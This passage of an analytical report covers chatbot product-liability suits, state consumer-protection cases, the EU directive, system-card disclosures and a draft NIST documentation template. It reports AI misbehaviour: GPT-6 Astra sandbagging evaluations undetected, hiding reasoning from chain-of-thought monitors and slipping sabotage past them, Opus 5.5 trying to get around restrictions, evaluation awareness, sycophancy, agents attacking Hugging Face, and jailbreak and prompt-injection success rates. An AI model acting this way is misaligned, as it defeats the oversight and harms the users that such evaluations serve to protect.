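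Many courts presume that people would have heeded an adequate warning, which leaves the company to show otherwise. While the Restatement was still in draft, Geistfeld argued in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* that without this presumption companies would have too little incentive to warn about risks they cannot remove. The draft instead put the burden of proof on plaintiffs. Geistfeld's argument is persuasive for a chatbot because the company controls both the warning and most of the records of what happened when no warning was given.

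Death is clearly a compensable injury, but users who became dependent on a chatbot or lost touch with reality without physical harm will find it harder to recover damages. In December 2025 a federal judge dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings on the ground that product liability in New York requires physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

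OpenAI also argues in its defence that Adam misused its product. In November 2025 it attributed his death at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", and cited terms of service that forbid users to ask for advice on suicide. In 1963 California's Supreme Court referred only to products that were unsafe for their intended use, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Failure to Follow Warnings and Instructions*, but courts now generally expect manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse as well. OpenAI had spent two years, starting in early 2023, training its models to refuse requests for self-harm instructions, so it can hardly call such requests unforeseeable.

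A warning also does not excuse a company from making a product safer when it reasonably can, which is why the families also allege defective design. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that an update had reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and an improvement in October does not prove that OpenAI could have made it before April, but they suggest that warnings were not the only remedy available.

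### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability law generally excludes services, so a developer that persuades a court that its chatbot is a service may avoid strict liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness. It could still face ordinary negligence claims, because service providers must also take reasonable care.

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. Lawyers' accounts differ on whether the court decided that the chatbot was a product. Mondaq's account says the question remains open, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court determined that it was.

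Both descriptions have some basis. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. But she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which requires a judge to assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties settled in January 2026, before any court had decided whether Character.AI was defective or had caused the boy's death.

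In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, the same day that OpenAI published its statement about long conversations. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and in its filings in the California cases it calls ChatGPT a "software based service". The court has not decided whether ChatGPT is a product or what caused his death.

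In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy joined *Raine* with other suits under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). His order covered 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). It did not address whether the claims were sound. In October lawyers filed four more suits, which they expected to be added to the same proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). One of the new plaintiffs alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her in April for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

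Some cases are in federal court. In April 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss or pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a wrongful-death suit, in favour of the state proceeding because he had "substantial doubt" that the state courts would resolve everything in it (Daily Journal, 2026). In Florida, OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, it also argued that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

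The strongest precedent for the plaintiffs may come from social media. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarded millions of dollars, and on 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) explains that she distinguished the apps' design from their content, which mattered because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people post. Meta expects to win on appeal.

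That distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot. The Raines complain about both ChatGPT's sycophantic design and particular sentences it wrote to their son. But OpenAI's own model wrote those sentences, so Section 230, which concerns other people's content, should protect OpenAI less than it protects a social network.

### The states' suits

State governments have mostly taken a different approach. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they mainly allege that OpenAI claimed ChatGPT was safe without good grounds while it was causing harm. The complaints cite help with suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and the collection of children's data. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*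 reports that the complaints also allege that the risks were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing.

The states rely mainly on consumer protection laws. A state can generally win under such a law by showing that a company misled people, without proving that a warning would have saved a particular person or that ChatGPT is a product. But these laws work best against companies that have made promises, because a false statement about safety is usually easier to prove than a deceptive omission of an important fact. A cautious company might therefore respond by promising less rather than disclosing more risks.

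TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that the states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices, and that Arkansas also wants limits on advanced AI testing. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The company introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026, and the incidents in the complaints may all predate that version. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, says some of the new protections do not work as intended.

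Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman first, in June, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Texas then sued them under its consumer protection laws (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Oregon filed a $2 billion suit against OpenAI on 17 November (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*). California's suit of 16 November concerns a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, according to the Associated Press (2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

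The decision to send Florida's case back settled which court would hear it but not whether OpenAI had broken the law. The eight states' claims were still allegations on 4 December, when Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) discussed them in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*.

### New product liability laws for software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, although a substantial software update can count as a new product.

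An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's instructions and warnings, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release. Compensation covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, which would help some chatbot users who suffered no physical injury.

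The directive also makes the case easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can also obtain a presumption of a defect or a causal link by showing that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, and it can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

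US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could bring cases. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to make users waive their rights, which matters because OpenAI has relied on its terms of service in *Raine*.

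Congress has been slow to legislate. When the eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, Kansas's attorney general said they were "not going to hold [their] breath" for a federal law, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

### Whether liability makes a disclosure law unnecessary

If courts can hold developers liable for failing to warn, legislators might not need to require disclosure at all. This argument has merit because liability needs no new agency, and the injured people who bring the cases have a strong reason to pursue them. Liability also adapts to new harms. Section 2(c) names no technology or type of injury, so a plaintiff can bring a claim over sycophancy before any legislature has addressed it.

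Lawsuits can also uncover facts that regulators miss. NHTSA did not investigate General Motors' airbag failures, but a lawyer for one victim's family found the altered ignition switch.

The threat of litigation may have hastened OpenAI's disclosure too. The company wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update but decided to speak sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". Outsiders cannot tell how much the lawsuit, rather than bad publicity or concern for users, influenced that decision.

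But the disclosure came more than four months after Adam's death. This delay is the main problem with relying on liability, since a plaintiff normally needs an injury before suing. A company may warn early because it fears being sued, but only if it expects injured people to find out what happened, prove causation and win enough money to matter. Each is uncertain for chatbots. The consumer product rules, by contrast, require a company to report within 24 hours, whether or not anyone has sued.

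The public may learn little even from a successful claim. Garcia and Character Technologies settled on undisclosed terms, which ended the chance of a trial that would have examined what the company knew. In *Raine*, Adam's chat logs are under seal. OpenAI says it wants to handle such cases with respect for the people involved. There are good reasons to keep a dead teenager's conversations private, but the seal also prevents other users from seeing the evidence.

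Liability can also discourage companies from recording dangers, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents and may use them as evidence. A similar motive kept the word "stall" out of GM's bulletin. Fear of lawsuits may also weaken a company's incentive to test, although section 2(c) limits the benefit of ignorance by covering risks that the company should have found.

American evidence rules offer some protection to companies that act on the risks they discover, because plaintiffs generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence. California, however, allows this evidence in strict liability cases, and the general rule does not cover the internal memo that led to the improvement.

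The European directive addresses some of these difficulties. Its presumptions would help establish causation, and its evidence rules would penalize withholding documents. But it cannot supply test results or memos that never existed, and it still applies mainly after someone has been harmed.

A statute requiring developers to keep dated records of known risks would make the duty to warn easier to enforce. In *Raine*, the parties may have to argue at length about when OpenAI learned that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. With a dated record of that risk, the court could focus on whether OpenAI should have told the parents.

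## What an AI risk disclosure contains

Large AI developers already publish something close to the dated record of known risks that would help the court in *Raine*. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes what the model can do, how they tested it, which risks they found and which safeguards they added.

The system card grew out of the model card, which Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every model to come with a short document stating its intended uses, the data it was tested on and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of their sample cards described a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program judged that someone was smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

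Chatbots do many more tasks than a smile detector, so their model cards are longer. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called Anthropic's card for that model a "150 page book". But length doesn't make a safety claim easier to check. For that, a reader needs particular facts about each stage of the developer's work.

### From hazard to residual risk

OpenAI's work on ChatGPT users in mental distress is a useful example, partly because one stage is missing. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company noted in the system card at GPT-5's release that it was still working on better tests for mental and emotional distress. It also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what such conversations look like and how the model should respond. In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI separates psychosis and mania from less severe signs,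 such as an isolated delusion. Readers need these definitions because a broader one produces a higher count. OpenAI summarised the guides in the post but did not reproduce them.

OpenAI tested the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, using an automated grader to score the answers. The earlier version of GPT-5 gave a fully acceptable answer in 27% of them. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so this score doesn't mean that ChatGPT was failing three-quarters of its distressed users. Readers need to know how the developer chose the test set to interpret the score.

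The number of test conversations matters too. With 1,000 independent conversations, the margin of error from chance is about three percentage points at most, but a large sample doesn't correct a grader's poor judgement. Even the psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two people tossing coins.

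Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, which researchers call elicitation effort. A model may fail to plan a cyberattack because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools and little time.

OpenAI's published process has five steps: define the problem, begin to measure it, have outside experts review the definitions, reduce the risk, and keep measuring. None of them sets a threshold, meaning a score that would stop a release. OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. Such tests might have caught the April 2025 problem earlier. But a developer that has not said in advance what result would be unacceptable can still release a model after a bad result.

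Developers set thresholds for some catastrophic risks. Anthropic, for example, distinguishes models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) from those that could help develop novel ones (CB-2). It can also change its thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. A reader comparing two reports needs to know whether a difference between them comes from a change in the model or in the threshold.

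OpenAI's safeguards for distressed users included retraining the model, routing sensitive conversations to safer models and expanding access to crisis hotlines. After adding safeguards, a developer has to measure again and say which of them were switched on. OpenAI published three comparisons for conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar emergencies:

| How OpenAI measured | Compared with | Fall in unsatisfactory answers |
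|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 as of 15 August 2025 | 65% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 677 answers | GPT-4o | 39% |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 hard conversations | The previous version of GPT-5 | 89% (from 73% of answers to 8%) |

The 89% figure is calculated from OpenAI's scores. All three comparisons show an improvement, but it was much smaller in the clinicians' ratings than in the automated grader's scores. Differences in the models used for comparison may explain some of that gap. The 65–80% improvement that OpenAI advertised came from applying the first method across all its categories of distress.

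The post does not give the starting rate, so readers cannot tell how many failures remain after a 65% fall. Suppose each of the 560,000 people who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week did so in one conversation. If the August model had mishandled 10% of those conversations, the updated model would still mishandle about 20,000 a week; if it had mishandled 1%, about 2,000. A useful statement of residual risk would estimate how many conversations the model still mishandles, with a margin of error, and describe them.

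### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) reports several unfavorable results. Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 5, mainly when people asked about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it was also worse at handling requests about surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

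Anthropic ran those agent tests without the additional safeguards that it applies in production. Such tests are useful because a safeguard may fail, but customers also need to know how the finished product behaves, which can be very different. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. Most people who ask for such help will therefore not reach the model that the Opus 5.5 cyber scores describe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of a single model with different safeguards, so one set of capability results can apply to two products with different residual risks.

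The summary of the Opus 5.5 card gives few numbers. "Slightly lower" could mean half a percentage point or five, and the scores appear only further into the card. Anthropic does give a numerical test for one serious risk, that AI might greatly speed up AI research. The company says its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it can attribute to AI.

Anthropic sought outside evidence on that question from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with access through the model's programming interface over 10 business days. Anthropic says the findings are consistent with its own conclusion. METR says its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular Anthropic threshold, and it did not assess whether the model's aims and behaviour match what its developer intended (alignment).

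For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2 because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts, but the summary does not list them. This reasoning depends on the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1, so a reader needs both models' cards to assess it.

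Anthropic calls the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" and refers readers to its August Risk Report. Nobody has observed a catastrophe of this kind, so Anthropic cannot publish a rate like those published for drug side effects. In the report, it instead argues from numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. This is better than giving only the word "low", because readers can challenge each claim separately. But readers who accept every claim can still disagree about how much risk "low" allows.

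According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also reported that Opus 5.5 tried to get around its restrictions about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, and that every attempt was of low severity. The article gives neither the number of trials nor the starting rate. An 85% reduction could mean a fall from 20 attempts to 3 in every 100 trials or in every 10,000, and a company deciding whether to leave the model running overnight would want to know which.

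### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with two accounts of its safety, a long system card and a page of seven points. The shorter one, *Safety overview* (2026), states that Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability under the company's safety framework. It explains, in language a reader with no technical training can understand, that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

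The rest of the overview is harder to check. OpenAI uses the words "significant" and "significantly" ten times but seldom says how large the difference was. The main exception is a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not give the number of flags or say how many serious cases the flagging system might have missed.

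That omission matters because Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, which is the most useful admission OpenAI makes in the overview. Before answering, such models write out a chain of thought, a working text that other programs can scan for signs of misbehaviour. Astra has more control over this text than Sol had and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past the monitors. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

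The overview also omits the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents attacked a company that hosts AI models. It mentions tighter internal security, but in the full card OpenAI explains that it introduced strict controls on training and testing after the attack. The two documents share a passage on alignment, but only the card includes a warning about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

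OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives specialists much more of what they need. OpenAI tested the main model, without its production safeguards, for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It published 95% confidence intervals for one set of these tests and took half of the prompts from an attacking program that it had not used to generate training data. Otherwise, Astra might have scored well only because it had learned to resist one attacker's methods. For tests concerning users under 18, OpenAI kept the protections for minors switched on, so those scores do not measure the same thing as the jailbreak scores.

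OpenAI also reports how well Astra resists indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The average success rate of the model's defence rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This is a large improvement, since the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, but the remaining risk depends on how many times somebody tries. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

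1 − 0.9979^1000 ≈ 88%.

The 88% figure is only an illustration, because real attacks are not independent. In some jailbreak tests, OpenAI accounts for persistence by counting the model as successful only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts. A per-attempt average is more useful when the developer also publishes a success rate for repeated attempts.

### How complete system cards are

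Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average was about 40 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The index covers everything a company discloses about its main model, not only the system card. Both the indicators and the group of companies had changed since 2024, so the lower average does not show that each company became more secretive. Wan and colleagues found companies especially reluctant to disclose their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people used their models after release, and the effects of that use.

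An index of this kind records whether a company has disclosed something, which is easier to score than whether the information is useful. A close reader can notice other faults. The blogger thezvi complained that Google often named a test but withheld the result in its card for Gemini 3 Pro, and found several instances of this in Anthropic's much longer card for Opus 4.5. Readers then know that the developer looked for a danger, but not whether it found one. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi also called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's. These are one commentator's opinions, but the complaint about missing results is easy to verify.

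### A drug label for ChatGPT

OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users are an exception to the industry's silence about effects after release. Converted into numbers of people at 800 million weekly users, the count in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), they fit into something like a drug label:

| Label section | ChatGPT, October 2025 |
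|---|---|
| Approved uses | No fixed list |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of users in a given week, or about 560,000 people; 0.01% of messages |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of users in a given week, or about 1.2 million people |
| Rate among comparable people who do not use ChatGPT | Not given |
| Evidence that ChatGPT causes these signs | Not given |
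| Rates by age and by length of use | Not given |
| Independent check of the estimates | Not given |

OpenAI notes that the two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The figures are also weekly. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would still be about 560,000. If they were different people each week and the number of users stayed constant, it would be about 29 million, or 3.6% of users. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing the share of users who show these signs at least once in a year.

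Detection errors add more uncertainty. OpenAI compares its task to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 200,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector caught 80% of them while wrongly flagging one in every 2,000 other users. It would flag 160,000 people correctly and about 400,000 by mistake, or 560,000 in total. The post gives no error rates that would let a reader rule this out. The true number could also be higher than OpenAI's estimate, because a detector misses some cases and many people in distress never mention it to a chatbot.

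Even an exact count would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. Some people develop psychosis or plan suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, and people in distress may be more likely to seek one out. OpenAI's figures are more like counts of the coincidental events that the FDA keeps off drug labels than a list of side effects.

A baseline would help, though a good one is hard to find. Surveys often ask people about the past year, whereas OpenAI looked for signs in what people typed during one week. A more promising approach would be to follow new users over time and compare them with similar people who had not started using ChatGPT.

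OpenAI could also get better evidence of causation than most manufacturers can. If it randomly assigned users to different versions in an A/B test and one group later showed more signs of mania, the difference between the versions would be the likely cause. Giving people a version that the company believes is harmful would be unethical, but OpenAI could compare users who received an improvement early with those who received it later, provided the order was random.

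Rates by age matter because parents want to know about teenagers rather than the average user. Rates by length of use matter because time spent with a chatbot is the closest equivalent to a drug's dose. If signs of emotional attachment or mania became more common as people spent more time with ChatGPT, OpenAI and its users would know where to look for possible harm. This pattern would not prove that the chatbot was responsible, since lonely or manic people may talk to it more. OpenAI could estimate rates by age and length of use from its records, although users' stated ages may be wrong.

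More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work, and some of them rated the quality of more than 1,800 of the model's answers. Those ratings do not measure how many users were in distress. To check that number, an outside researcher would need access to a sample of conversations, including some that the detector did not flag, with strict protection for the people who wrote them.

Despite these gaps, the estimates are useful because doctors and regulators learned from them that even a rare problem could involve hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users.

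### Uses, updates, tests and attackers

A chatbot has no list of approved uses, so developers can test only a sample of what people do with it. OpenAI builds some of its tests from real, difficult conversations between people and its models. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment tests, but that the testing "still has limits". Tests based on past problems tend to miss new uses, such as asking for deeply personal advice, which surprised OpenAI in 2025. Developers can partly compensate by disclosing what they have not tested. OpenAI did this for distress in the GPT-5 system card, two months before it had better results to report.

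Both a model's behaviour and its card can also change after the card comes out. By the end of September, OpenAI had revised the Astra card several times. It corrected scores on HealthBench, its test of answers about health, because it had set up the test incorrectly, and it added notes on the limits of its alignment tests. A public change log records these edits, so a reader who relied on the original scores can find out that they were wrong.

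Comparing models across cards is harder. OpenAI warns that its figures for an older model may come from a later version than the one it tested at launch, and that most scores from past cards can't be compared directly because its tests and graders have changed. Developers should therefore report the exact model version and test date with each result. Running some old tests on new models would also help, even after the tests have become too easy to show progress, because a sudden drop in scores would still reveal a fault.

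Evaluation awareness can make test results unreliable, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. OpenAI measures "verbalised metagaming", in which a model's chain of thought includes reasoning about the grading, rewards or oversight it expects. It treats this as more serious if the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful.

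This measure captures only what the model writes down. Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol did, so a low rate of metagaming could mean either that it rarely thinks about its graders or that it rarely mentions them. Anthropic's Risk Report similarly acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Developers can respond by publishing how often a model appears to notice a test, whether it behaves worse when it does not, and how test results compare with its behaviour in ordinary use.

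OpenAI also revised the Astra card to explain which alignment tests it had constructed after training. This matters because a test that closely resembles the training material can show that a model learned that material without showing that it will behave well elsewhere. OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Some details are dangerous to publish. A list of prompts that defeated a safeguard would help others defeat it, and a precise account of how a model failed to design a weapon might suggest how to help it succeed. Anthropic's Risk Report includes a section on the scope of redactions. But attackers gain little from learning how many prompts a developer tried, which version it tested, whether the safeguards were on or how wide the margin of error was. These are the facts most often needed to check a safety claim, so the danger of helping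 attackers is a poor reason to omit them.

Some material must stay secret, so readers depend on outsiders who have seen it and on the terms those outsiders worked under. METR disclosed that its agreement with Anthropic was unpaid, that it drafted the summary of its findings for the Opus 5.5 card, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. There is no sign that Anthropic softened anything, and a developer may need to remove a dangerous detail or correct a mistake. Readers could trust such summaries more if developers could request changes only for those reasons and evaluators could report any request they refused.

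## What NIST asks AI developers to document

AI developers mostly decide for themselves which facts go into a system card. In July 2026 NIST published a draft template for such documents, AI 300-1, by Amironesei and Dunietz. A developer could fill in every required part of the template without mentioning any risk, but would disclose much more by also following the draft's recommendations.

### How NIST works

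NIST cannot order an AI company to publish anything or penalise one that doesn't. It drafts guidance with advice from companies, researchers and others, and relies on other organisations to use it. Developers may speak more freely to an agency that cannot punish them. But NIST also has a reason to avoid asking for anything companies would reject, because voluntary guidance only has an effect if organisations adopt it.

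NIST's general guide to the subject, the AI Risk Management Framework, dates from 2023. Other organisations can adapt it to their own field by writing a "profile". The *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows how. The framework still appears on NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency last updated in September 2026.

NIST finished its own profile for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in July 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). At the same time, it released a first draft of AI 800-1, on how developers can keep people from misusing powerful models. NIST invited comments on a second draft until 15 March 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. AI 800-1 appears still to be a draft, since the timeline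 in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends with the close of that consultation.

The second draft came from the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST that was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it was recently renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center tests advanced models with American AI organisations and uses that experience to write voluntary guidance.

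In January 2026 the center published a draft of AI 800-2, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can score automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the advice on choosing the tests, running them and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, and no final version seems to have followed. The center's newest draft concerns "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, gives 22 February as the deadline for comments.

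AI 800-2 and the uplift draft are mainly about testing a model well. AI 300-1 is about what to tell the public afterwards.

### The eight parts of the template

AI 300-1 is meant for any organisation and any type of AI model, from a large chatbot to a small program that makes predictions. It therefore has two layers. A base template sets the minimum for every model, and a default profile adds detail and makes some optional parts recommended or required:

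| Part of the document | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms |
| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
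| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

The identifying information must let a reader tell whether a given model is the one the document describes. A document that identified a model only as "GPT-4o" would probably not conform, because more than one version had that name. Yet the default profile only recommends a version number for a model, while it requires one for a dataset that outsiders can obtain. It also requires each edition of the document to have its own identifier, which would help readers notice when a developer had revised its claims.

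In the intended use part, a developer can describe the tasks it built the model for, the model's limitations and any uses it advises against. The usage rights part covers licence terms and payment. The design part describes how the developer built the model and which performance measures it aimed for.

The training part can describe any effort to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. The profile also recommends a separate document for each training dataset, but a developer may relax the requirements for those documents if it lacks the information or cannot reveal it.

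The profile recommends that developers publish evaluation results and say which tests were automated, which relied on people and which used both. The distinction between automated and human testing mattered in OpenAI's work on distressed users. Reporting margins of error and the terms of outside evaluators' access is optional. The template has no field for release thresholds or elicitation effort.

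The profile recommends that developers explain how they monitor the model after release. It also recommends incident reports if the model was in use before the developer published the current edition of the document. A log of changes to the model and a report on its performance in use are optional. The draft does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. NIST is working on incidents separately. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans to examine what AI developers and others need to report and share with one another, and it may write guidance on harm from misuse and malfunction as well as on cyberattacks.

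Governance covers the policies the developer followed, whom it consulted and who paid for the work. These details are all optional, but the profile recommends that the developer explain how it checked the document's accuracy.

In field 6.6, under evaluation, NIST asks developers to analyze the model's "known vulnerabilities, risks, and impacts" and to provide evidence. The analysis should cover known residual risks and, for generative AI, the risk that the model will produce illegal material. But the profile recommends the field only if somebody has publicly documented harm and traced it to this model or similar ones. For datasets, the same condition makes the risk field required. Amironesei and Dunietz give no reason for treating models more leniently, which is odd because the public uses models rather than datasets.

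A developer that claims to conform must say whether it followed the base template or a particular profile. It can leave recommended fields empty without invalidating its claim. It must put any information it publishes in the matching field, or refer to it there, so readers know where to look.

### A chatbot with a fault that only its developer knows about

The developer of Wren, a hypothetical chatbot, runs it as an app and licenses it to other companies. Parents sometimes ask Wren how much of a children's medicine to give. The right dose depends on the child's weight in kilograms, but some parents state the weight in pounds. The developer runs 500 test conversations and finds that Wren treats pounds as kilograms in 30 of them (6%). This mistake more than doubles the dose, because a child who weighs 44 pounds weighs only 20 kilograms.

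The developer adds a filter to its own app. In a repeat of the test, the filter catches 25 of the 30 mistakes and leaves 5, or 1%. One parent has complained to customer support about a wrong dose, but nobody outside the company knows there is a pattern.

The default profile has several places for this information:

| Field | What the developer could write | What the profile asks |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Wren is unreliable at calculating doses | Recommended, because the developer knows that people will try it |
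| Out-of-scope use | Do not use Wren to calculate doses | Optional |
| Performance limitations | Wren sometimes mistakes pounds for kilograms | Recommended, because a test found a limit that users would not expect |
| Evaluation metrics and results | The mistake occurred in 30 of 500 test conversations | Recommended |
| Risk and impact analyses | A child could receive more than twice the right dose | Recommended only if harm from this or a similar model is already public |
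| Incident reports | A parent complained about a wrong dose | Recommended, because Wren was already in use |

To conform to the default profile, however, the developer would need to publish only information identifying the model, a short description of it, a document identifier, and the licence terms. It could leave out everything in the table. It could also publish Wren's excellent scores on a mathematics test and omit the dosing test. The draft recommends, but does not require, that developers report the findings and limitations of their tests and make their documents factual and precise.

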